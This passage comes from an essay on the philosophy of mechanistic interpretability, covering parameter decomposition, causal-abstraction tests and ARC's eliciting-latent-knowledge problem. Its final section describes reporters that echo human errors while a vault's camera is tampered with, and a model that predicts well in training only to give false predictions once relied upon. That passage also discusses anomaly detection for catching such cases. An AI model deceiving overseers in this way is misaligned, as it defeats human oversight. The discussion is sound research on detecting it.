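The obvious candidates for parts are single units and attention heads, the copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel in each layer. Neither matches functions reliably, since many units respond to unrelated properties and several heads may share one function. Researchers therefore have to find a better way to divide the network, and there are two main approaches.

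The older method breaks up activations. Researchers train a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates one layer of the original. It has many features, each of which activates when the layer's input points far enough in a certain direction and then adds a fixed pattern to the output. Training favours imitations with only a few features active at a time, because these are easier to read. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found separate pathways for rough size and last digit used features of this kind.

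The parts in such an account belong to the transcoder, which substitutes for part of the network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the transcoder's functions have a different form from the network's own, so it is hard to relate them to the weights that do the computing. A transcoder's features may therefore help us understand what happens in the network without existing in it, like Hummel and Biederman's infinitely fast links.

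Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the company Goodfire, break up the weights instead. Here is a small example of what this means. Suppose two units each receive the inputs *a* and *b*. One computes 3*a* + *b* and the other computes *a* + 3*b*, so there are four weights. We can split these weights into two pieces:

- One piece takes *a* + *b* and sends twice that amount to both units.
- The other takes *a* − *b*, and sends it to one unit and its negative to the other.

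Together the two pieces give 2(*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 3*a* + *b* for one unit and 2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = *a* + 3*b* for the other, as before. Each piece uses all four weights, so neither belongs to a single unit. When *a* and *b* are equal, *a* − *b* is zero, so you could delete the piece that takes it without changing the result.

We could also split the same weights into a piece that handles *a* and a piece that handles *b*. If the two inputs are usually equal, the first split is better, since one piece is enough most of the time. If one input is usually zero, splitting by input is better for the same reason. So the right split depends on which inputs the network usually gets, as well as on the weights. Similarly, anyone analyzing Millikan's washing machine has to decide which conditions are normal.

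The method of Bushnaq and colleagues looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input, and it favours simple parts. They note that without the preference for simplicity, one could meet the other criteria by treating the whole network as a single part. Cummins faced the same problem with analyses that are true but worthless. He relied on judgement to rule them out, while this method uses a formula to penalise them.

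Their most distinctive demand is that it should be possible to remove any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, without harm. Removing them all at once is not a sufficient test, because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests random ones and also searches for the ones that do the most damage.

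They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2 per cent, for each word or word-fragment. To see how much of the model's ability these pieces captured, they measured its loss with different pieces left in, then found the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss.

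| Pieces left in | Loss | Share of the original training that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without a small remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces in full, others cut by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance for the input | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last rows look poor, but much of a model's training goes into small late improvements. For comparison, they cite an earlier study that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with 16 million features and got a figure of 10 per cent. (The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they assume that both models used their training equally efficiently.)

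They also compared their pieces with transcoders in the small model. For the same number of active parts, the pieces lost less performance than the transcoders under all three ways of counting parts. This clear lead disappeared when they trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, though transcoders still did worse on objectives they weren't trained for. So the performance figures alone give little reason to prefer either kind of part. The better reason to prefer the pieces is that they are made of the model's own weights.

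The harshest test searched for combinations of removals that would damage the model's predictions. A search of 20 steps changed the predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The change was 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, which means the output had broken down. The researchers don't think a good decomposition should survive every possible removal, but they accept that theirs is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches. So the pieces that the method rates as unneeded still matter in some combinations.

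### Are large networks too complex?

A more general objection is that a large network may have no analysis that is both accurate and simple enough for a person to follow. One version of this objection is that there are no separate parts to find. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson observed in 1993 that in many multilayer networks the whole carries out a complex function, but no separate part carries out any of the subfunctions into which one might analyse it. Bushnaq and colleagues assume the opposite for the networks they study, and say that without some modularity nobody could decompose them. They find that a few hundred pieces account for much of the model's computation on each input, which is some evidence for the assumption, at least in a small model. But the model does badly when a search removes the wrong pieces, which weakens that evidence.

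On the other version, there are parts, but too many of them. If a four-layer model uses 205 pieces on a single word, a diagram of how they interact will already be hard to take in, and the models people use are far larger. Such an account would be better than a list of every multiplication, but it might still be too complicated to understand.

One reply is that we rarely need a complete account. A physiologist can explain how blood circulates without describing every cell. If someone asks why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 rather than 85, it is enough to describe its two pathways for addition. Weiskopf would add that a system can be too complicated to understand part by part and still have a simple functional description.

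This is a good reply when we want to explain a particular capacity, but it helps Kästner and Crook less, because they want an account of a model's entire functional structure. They see complexity as a reason for doing this work. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so we have to understand its organisation to know what it will do in new situations. But the objection is strongest where a complete explanation would be most valuable. An engineer who wants to be sure that an airport scanner will never miss a weapon can't set aside the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, since the failure might come from them.

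### Parts before capacities

Mechanistic interpretability researchers, like Cummins, explain what a whole can do in terms of simpler capacities and their organisation, but they also locate those capacities and intervene on them. Cummins's 1975 definition of function requires only that a part be able to do something and that a good analysis mention it. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which would be hard to do with only a flow chart of its capacities.

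Researchers who study neural networks often don't have a particular capacity to start from. Weiskopf notes that psychologists usually analyse a capacity first and then look for structures that fit the analysis. Nanda and colleagues could work in a similar way because they had trained their network to add. Parameter decomposition reverses the order. It only has to preserve the model's output, whether right or wrong, and researchers then ask what each piece does by looking at the text for which it matters.

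In the model's second layer, for example, they found a piece that responds to certain linking verbs, including "is". Together with another piece, it detects "it" combined with such a verb. On Cummins's definition, this is something the two pieces can do, but not yet their function. It would become their function in an analysis that explains some capacity of the whole model using the fact that they detect this combination.

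Bushnaq and colleagues analyse a few behaviours this way, including closing brackets. The standard of correctness for brackets doesn't depend on the model, since an open bracket needs a matching closed one. The analysis therefore explains how the model gets something right, and would count as functional analysis for Rumana as well as for Cummins. These studies cover only a small share of the 10,000 pieces. For most of the rest, the researchers have found parts without yet knowing which of the model's capacities, if any, those parts help to explain.

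## How an interpretation of a network is tested, and how many pass

Parameter decomposition finds a network's parts first and looks for their jobs afterwards. A researcher can instead start with a guess about the steps a network takes to do a task, then test whether any of its states stand for the results of those steps. Cummins also wanted an interpretation to cover intermediate results, such as the carried 1 in a sum. To check whether a state stands for such a result, you have to change the state, which is easy to do in a neural network.

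### Swapping one state for another

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. The researcher's hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and that a certain state in the middle of the network stands for *S*. She tests this with an interchange intervention:

1. She runs the network on (2, 3, 4). It outputs 9, and the middle state should stand for 5.
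2. She runs it on (1, 1, 7) and copies the middle state, which should stand for 2.
3. She runs it on (2, 3, 4) again, but puts the copied state in place of the original and lets the rest of the network carry on.

If she is right, the network now adds 2 and 4 and outputs 6. If the state stood for *a* alone, the output would be 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and if it stood for *b* + *c*, the output would be 2 + 8 = 10. The output would still be 9 if the network didn't use the state at all, or if the state stood for the whole sum, since 1 + 1 + 7 is also 9. One swap can't distinguish all the hypotheses, so researchers try many pairs of inputs.

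*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. On a task with only two possible answers, a score of about 50 per cent may be due to chance.

These swaps test for causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if, given a mapping between the two, it predicts the effects of interventions on the network. This is a stricter Tower Bridge. The lower span is the network, the upper span is the simple model, and there is now an extra tower in the middle, connecting a state of the network to *S*. The two spans must still match when someone changes the middle of the lower one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formula that amounts to this:

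τ(run of *L* under *i*) = run of *H* under ω(*i*)

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the simple model and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the simple model, and τ translates the network's states into the simple model's. In the example, *i* inserts the copied state, ω(*i*) sets *S* to 2, and both sides give 6. A state that is only correlated with *S*, like the ripples in the pond, would fail the test, because changing it wouldn't change the output in the right way.

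### Finding the state to swap

The example assumes that the researcher can locate the state for *S*, but in a trained network that state is rarely a single unit. Suppose unit 1 holds 0.6*S* − 0.8*c* and unit 2 holds 0.8*S* + 0.6*c*. The next layer outputs 1.4 times unit 2 minus 0.2 times unit 1, which always equals *S* + *c*.

| | *S* | *c* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (2, 3, 4) | 5 | 4 | −0.2 | 6.4 | 9 |
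| Run on (1, 1, 7) | 2 | 7 | −4.4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| *S* from the second run, *c* from the first | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

Copying unit 1 alone from the second run would give 9.84, and copying unit 2 alone would give 8.16. But 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2 always equals *S*, and a similar formula gives *c*. These formulas rotate the axes on which we plot the two activations, so that one axis is *S* and the other is *c*. This rotation is an alignment map. The researcher applies it, replaces the value on the *S* axis, and reverses the rotation to get the activations in the table's last row.

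She usually doesn't know the right rotation in advance, so she trains it. In distributed alignment search, which Geiger proposed with other colleagues, she starts with an arbitrary rotation and decides how many of the new axes belong to *S*. For each pair of inputs, she makes the swap and compares the network's output with the one the hypothesis predicts. An algorithm then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the two outputs closer. Finally, she measures the score on pairs she didn't use for training.

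Geiger and colleagues report that this method succeeded on a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. People and chimpanzees can learn this, but nobody has shown that pigeons can. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a neural network trained on the task, no group of units corresponded to the separate checks, but the algorithm matched the network after its activations were rotated.

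Training searches for the map that best fits the hypothesis's predictions, so a good score is evidence for the hypothesis only if a false one would have scored badly.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, given five assumptions:

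- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network gets its answers. To see how the proof manages without one, suppose that our network really adds *b* and *c* first, so that no state stands for *a* + *b*. Suppose also that the inputs are single digits. We can still build a map on which the hypothesis about *S* passes every test:

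1. Each input produces its own pattern in the middle layer, so we can give each pattern a code that identifies the input, such as 234 for (2, 3, 4).
2. The map puts this code on the axis labelled *S*, and puts the same information in another form on the remaining axis. To read *S*, we decode 234 and add 2 and 3.
3. After the swap, the *S* axis holds 117 and the other axis still holds the information from 234. No input produces this combination, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activations it should correspond to.
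4. We therefore choose. We decode both values, work out that 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and make the combination correspond to some pattern that leads the network to output 6.

The network duly outputs 6, although it has never added *a* to *b*. We did that.

As with the adding machine that multiplies, the algorithm is in the map. The map computes *S* when we read the state, and it computes the answer when we choose the state to swap in. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and respond to each pattern as it always does, so the map isn't direct by Cummins's standard.

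The cheat is harder to spot in a network. Anyone can look at the display on Cummins's machine and see that it shows the sum. But an alignment map also writes to the network, so the 6 is the network's real output and the cheat looks like a successful experiment.

Geiger and colleagues see this theorem as a stronger form of Putnam's argument about the rock. David Chalmers had answered Putnam by requiring a physical system to have separate parts for the separate parts of a computation, with the right causal relations between them. But the map above meets this requirement, since it has separate axes for *S* and the rest, and changing them has exactly the right effects. Adding counterfactuals and interventions to Cummins's account therefore doesn't define the notion of directness that he left undefined.

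### High scores for untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with two pairs, using a three-layer network that was right over 99 per cent of the time. They compared rotations with a more flexible kind of map, a reversible neural network. With rotations, the score for the natural algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the separate checks are easiest to find earlier in the network. With flexible maps, the score was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the checks take place. Flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on a network whose weights were still random.

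One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible maps were too small for it, since the network's activations seem to contain the information.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a mango to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with flexible maps, the algorithm got a perfect score in models of every size before any training. A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

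Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through its training. It began to do the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. The rotations' score rose roughly as the model improved, which is how a measure of what the model has learned should behave. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. A rigid map may miss states that the network uses, a flexible one may find states that aren't there, and there is no principle for deciding how flexible a map should be. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

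### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Rival interpretations can pass even without such powerful maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could test a huge number of candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

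The network had two hidden layers of three units. Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in it and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A reading passed if translating a unit's inputs and applying the gate gave the same result as running the unit and translating its activation, which is the Tower Bridge condition for a single unit. On average, 535.8 readings passed per circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where every swap gave the predicted output. They found 159, with some for each algorithm.

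A simple unit shows how one circuit can have so many readings. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit is an "or" gate, and if we count only activations above 1.5, it is an "and" gate. Both readings are correct. They compete because the researchers allow each unit only two values, while this one has three. So some of the competition between explanations comes from the vocabulary researchers use to state them.

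The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places an algorithm could be located rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer readings, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the drop levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

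These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different units. But if a network has spare units that can do the same job, both explanations may be right. Explanations that give different steps are a bigger problem, since someone who wants to repair a network needs to know which steps it takes. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether such differences matter for every purpose. In classical mechanics, for example, Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

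### Dictionaries and card shuffles

Researchers who don't have an algorithm in mind often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from another network's activations, so that a few features add up to the activations for any given input. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several of these on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were the same under different seeds.

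Later that year Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued that the disagreement depends a good deal on how the dictionaries are trained. With suitable training choices, they reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Features that appear under every seed are more likely to reflect something in the network, though two dictionaries could also agree because they share a bias.

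Rival readings can also come from different groups of researchers. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied small networks that had learned group multiplication. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and a network given two of these shuffles has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The researchers concluded that the networks represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices.

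In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same kind of task and found a different algorithm, which sorts shuffles into sets. If one shuffle moves card 2 to position 4, and the next moves whatever is in position 4 to position 1, then the combined shuffle is in the set of shuffles that move card 2 to position 1. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined shuffle.

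Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues then found structure in these networks that both accounts had missed, and took a step towards unifying them. They tested whether an explanation let them prove, with less work than trying every input, that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on shuffles of five cards. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. So rival interpretations of a network may be incomplete descriptions of the same thing, and a stricter test can show this.

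### How simple the map must be

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. There is a good reason to do this, because if *S* lies along a direction in a layer's activations, a unit in the next layer can pick it out with its weights alone. Geiger and colleagues point out that neuroscientists rely on the same idea when they look for information in the brain. Allowing only linear maps would also make Cummins's requirement of directness less subjective, since we would ask whether the network's next layer could pick out *S* instead of how much work a reader has to do.

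However, not all networks store information this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of an activation pattern showed which symbol it was, and its size showed the symbol's place in the sequence. When they wrote, nobody had found such a case in a large pretrained language model. But researchers can't discover one using only linear maps, because that method assumes there are none.

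Linear maps can also give a hypothesis a better score than it deserves. Suppose unit 1 already holds the total, *S* + *c*, and passes it to the output, while unit 2 holds *S* − *c*, which nothing later in the network uses. Half the sum of the two units is *S*, and half their difference is *c*. If we replace an *S* of 5 with an *S* of 2 and leave *c* at 4, unit 1 goes from 9 to 6 and so does the output. The hypothesis that this layer passes on *S* for a later step to use gets a perfect score, although the network has already finished adding. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised a concern of this kind about distributed alignment search. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling what a network does.

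The reason for preferring linear maps comes from the network, but researchers choose to rule out all other maps, usually before they know how the network stores the variable they are looking for.

### Short descriptions and axioms

Cummins suggested that a direct interpretation is one that isn't too complex. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) develop a precise version of this idea in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's real behaviour from it. Then they set a limit on the size of the corrections and look for the shortest explanation.

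This would count against the map made of codes, provided that the total includes the length of the map. The rotation in the example needs only one angle. The other map needs rules for coding and decoding, the algorithm itself, and a way to choose activations that lead to each answer. But length depends on the language of the description, as it did for Cummins's machine. The researcher chooses that language, and the network determines how far its description can be shortened in it. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, so they measure the length of a rearranged version of the network instead. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would help much in deciding between explanations. In their experiments it didn't single out one explanation, and they ask why we should reject a quite different explanation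 for having one extra unit.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy looks only at outputs, and never checks directly that the network's intermediate states match those of the algorithm. They propose four axioms, which use one function to translate activations into the algorithm's terms and another to translate back:

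- **Prefix equivalence.** If we run the network up to any step and translate its state, we get what the algorithm gives at that step.
- **Component equivalence.** If we translate the network's state before a step and apply the algorithm's version of that step, we get the translation of the network's next state.
- **Prefix replaceability.** If we run the algorithm up to a step, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish, the output doesn't change.
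- **Component replaceability.** The output also doesn't change if we replace only one of the network's steps in this way.

Each axiom must hold for all but a small share of inputs. We need to check whole sequences as well as single steps because errors build up. If each of ten steps is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right about 90 per cent of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues say that the axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. The map made of codes shows that they aren't sufficient, because it satisfies all four. For the input (2, 3, 4), it decodes the state to an *S* of 5, as the algorithm does, and translates back by picking activations that lead to 9. The axioms don't limit how much computation the translations may do. Whether an interpretation meets the axioms depends on the network, but also on the translations, the division into steps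 and the permitted share of errors, all of which the researcher chooses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the researcher a much smaller role. They argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its computations over the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is then faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives match the network's, layer by layer. If so, there is a fact that rival interpretations can get right or wrong. But an algorithm such as "add *a* and *b*" produces a number, not a pattern of activations, so someone has to translate between them before they can be compared. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make clear what researchers hope to find, but their definition doesn't specify which translations to allow.

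### New inputs

In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with sentences, the maps failed when tested on people's names that hadn't appeared in their training, which suggests they had partly memorised what to do with particular names. A researcher can therefore require an interpretation to keep working on new inputs. The result depends on the network and the map rather than on her, although she chooses which inputs count as new examples of the same task. A map that had itself learned the whole algorithm might also pass, so a better test is whether the interpretation predicts when the network will go wrong. The flexible maps do badly on this test, since they gave perfect scores to models that couldn't do the task at all.

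Geiger and colleagues also use prediction to decide when a trivial mapping matters. They consider a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit checks whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four objects at once, without checking the second pair separately. The second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree, so a map can still recover whether it matches from those two values. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, the algorithm with two separate checks is an abstraction of this circuit, though many people would say the circuit doesn't really use that algorithm. To change only the variable for the second pair, you would have to replace some of the circuit's functions with others.

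Geiger and colleagues don't see what more than the mapping we could need if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour. We can use the mapping to find what to change in the system to get a given effect, and a good explanation lets us do that, on the theory of causal explanation they favour. They even suggest that the theorem is good news, since it gives a recipe for controlling any network that does a task. This overrates the map made of codes. To use it you must already have worked out the answer you want, so it gives you control of the output without any understanding of the network.

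An interpretation has to meet a higher standard when we want to use it to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen. If a child really checks each pair and compares the results, she should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows instead of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. A circuit that skips the second check gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to find such variables in language models and found that the variables helped to predict how the models would do on variants of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gives the price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues conclude that useful maps pick out states native to how the system works, which depends partly on how it learns. They therefore expect the right limits on maps to differ between brains and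 artificial networks.

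## What the theory implies about what a model knows

Researchers who test an interpretation of a small network already know the answer to every sum they give it. Interpretations would be more valuable if people could use them to learn facts that nobody can check directly. If a network makes good predictions because its computation takes account of a hidden fact, its internal states may be the only place to look for that fact.

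### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem with an imaginary vault. The vault contains a diamond on a pedestal, a camera, and many devices for stopping thieves. A trained network called the predictor takes in the camera's video so far and a sequence of actions the devices could perform, and outputs the video the camera would record next. A search program tries many sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

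Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them only by the video. A sequence might let a thief leave a fake on the pedestal, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the video would show nothing wrong. Extra cameras may not help for long, because the search will then favour sequences that look good on all of them.

But the predictor got these videos right. If the camera will go on showing a diamond only because a thief is going to tamper with it, some part of the predictor's computation must account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and ask how to extract it. They first consider a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" Engineers would train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the answer,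 and hope that it also answered correctly in cases that people can't judge.

### Two reporters

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate the probability of each variable's possible values. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in the room. The people questioning it think in terms of other variables, such as where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag".

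The *direct translator*, the reporter the engineers want, uses the predictor's points to find the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people judge correctly, so correctly labelled training examples don't favour either one. If people label some examples wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. When a thief leaves a good enough fake on the pedestal, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

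A reporter is an interpretation of the predictor, so we can ask whether it is direct in Cummins's sense. The human simulator is not, because it does all the reasoning itself and ignores the predictor's internal states, just as someone who "multiplies" on an adding machine ignores the display. This is a good reason to reject it, but Cummins did not define directness and only suggested that it might depend on complexity.

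Christiano and colleagues describe a case in the Game of Life in which complexity could favour the wrong reporter. The game is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand cells, and from changes in these numbers they infer that there are objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator needs only people's rules about how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator may be both shorter and faster. Choosing the simplest interpretation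 would then mean choosing the human simulator, which leaves the diamond unprotected.

### Predicting a diamond for the normal reason

Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge. They listed signs that together strongly suggest that a model knows a fact, without claiming that any of them is necessary. One is that some feature of the model's computation is reliably correlated with the fact, and that the model makes better predictions because of this correlation. Another is that a particular output is much better if the fact is true than if it is false. For example, if a thief makes the camera replay the last hour, the clock in the video will be an hour slow. A prediction that shows the clock an hour slow is good only if someone has tampered with the camera.

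The Alignment Research Center's 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), shifted the focus from the model's states to the reasons for its predictions. The method starts with a set of cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predicted videos have a very specific pattern, since millions of pixels form an image of a diamond that hardly changes from one moment to the next. There should be an explanation of how the network's weights produce this pattern. If the network simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the network predicts a video of the diamond in a new case, we ask whether the same explanation covers it.

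The proposal is to count an action as not stealing the diamond if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The picture is as steady as before, but now because the thief made something that reflects light in the same way. Even a copy that was perfect down to the last atom would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same. In effect, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is there if the diamond's presence helps explain the prediction.

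Real networks will have several reasons for a prediction, and some of the training cases may be bad ones that nobody noticed. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 10,000 cases. In 9,000 nobody tried to steal it, in 999 a locked door stopped the thief, and in one a thief tampered with the camera. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.1 per cent of cases. They therefore treat any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9 per cent of cases as possibly the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons together cover 9,999 cases, so such a set can leave out tampering, and a new case that depends on tampering raises an alarm. Every such set must include the locked door, because the other two reasons cover only 9,001 cases.

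This test would also raise a false alarm if the vault stopped a thief in some clever way that had never come up in training. The Alignment Research Center proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Both normally and after a clever defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. If a thief has tampered with both, they agree because of the tampering. So the test should look for the latest common cause of the two readings and ignore how that cause came about. The Center had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanation.

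It admitted that it didn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation, which the whole proposal depends on. It also noted that the test would rule nothing out if researchers could choose any cases they liked as the ones a reason covers. Unrestricted alignment maps had the same problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding explanations as a search problem once there is a formal definition and a way to check candidates. It expresses tentative optimism that mechanistic interpretability would provide what the plan needs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists the detection of abnormal reasons as an optional ingredient of ARC's programme.

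### What Cummins's account supplies

The predictor's weights and activations explain its videos, so it isn't obvious why anyone should mention a diamond. Cummins would answer, as he did for adding machines, that an interpretation shows what the network simulates, which here is the events in a vault. A state stands for the diamond if it tracks the diamond in that simulation. This also explains why two very different predictors can both represent the diamond. One might treat objects as basic while the other models only atoms and light, but both simulate the same events.

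Cummins's theory doesn't give a state a unique content. The states that track the diamond also have contents in terms of code numbers, but those are harmless here. The important rival to "the diamond is on the pedestal" is "the camera will show a diamond", which is true in exactly the same training cases. On the 1989 account, asking which of the two a state represents makes sense only if we say which function the predictor is simulating. The Alignment Research Center's test partly avoids this problem, because it compares the reasons for two predictions without first labelling any state. But people still choose the training cases, and therefore which reason counts as normal.

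Christiano and colleagues use the old theory of miasma, or bad air, to show that a reporter may have to translate into concepts that don't match the model's own. A model might attribute flu to viruses while people attribute it to miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say there was miasma, since something real causes such outbreaks and "miasma" is people's word for it. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. Cummins can accept both answers, because for him representation comes in degrees, and the miasma theory simulates outbreaks of disease badly but not hopelessly. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't treat the reporter's failure on such a question as decisive, because the concept of miasma is too vague.

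Cummins's account also doesn't imply that a system believes what it represents. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he calls a tight link between representation and belief "extremely problematic". So if a state of the predictor s-represents the diamond as being in a thief's bag, it doesn't follow that the predictor believes the diamond is there.

Whether a state counts as a belief hardly matters for the vault, because the owner of the diamond needs only a state that reliably stands for the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks, and they chose questions about the world to avoid deciding whether the AI is lying. Belief matters more in another case that the Alignment Research Center hoped to cover, in which a model predicts accurately during training only as a means to some other goal, then gives false predictions once people rely on it. Calling this deception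 requires saying that the model believes one thing and outputs another, and s-representation alone doesn't justify that.

### Three ways to get a wrong answer

The difference between a representation's target and its content also matters here, because a state can be about the diamond and still be wrong. Suppose the diamond is in a thief's bag, but the reporter answers that it is on the pedestal. The mistake could have come about in at least three ways:

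| Target of the state that the reporter reads | Content of that state | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| where the diamond is | in the thief's bag | the reporter doesn't pass this on |
| where the diamond is | on the pedestal | the predictor has made an error |
| what the camera will show | a diamond on the pedestal | the researchers took it to be about the diamond itself |

These cases need different remedies. In the first, the engineers should train a better reporter. In the second, they should train a better predictor, because a reporter that translated this state faithfully would only repeat the mistake. Christiano and colleagues don't ask for more than a faithful translation. They count their problem as solved if the reporter never gives an answer that the model clearly "knows" to be worse than another. In the third case the state is correct, and the researchers need to find a different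 one.

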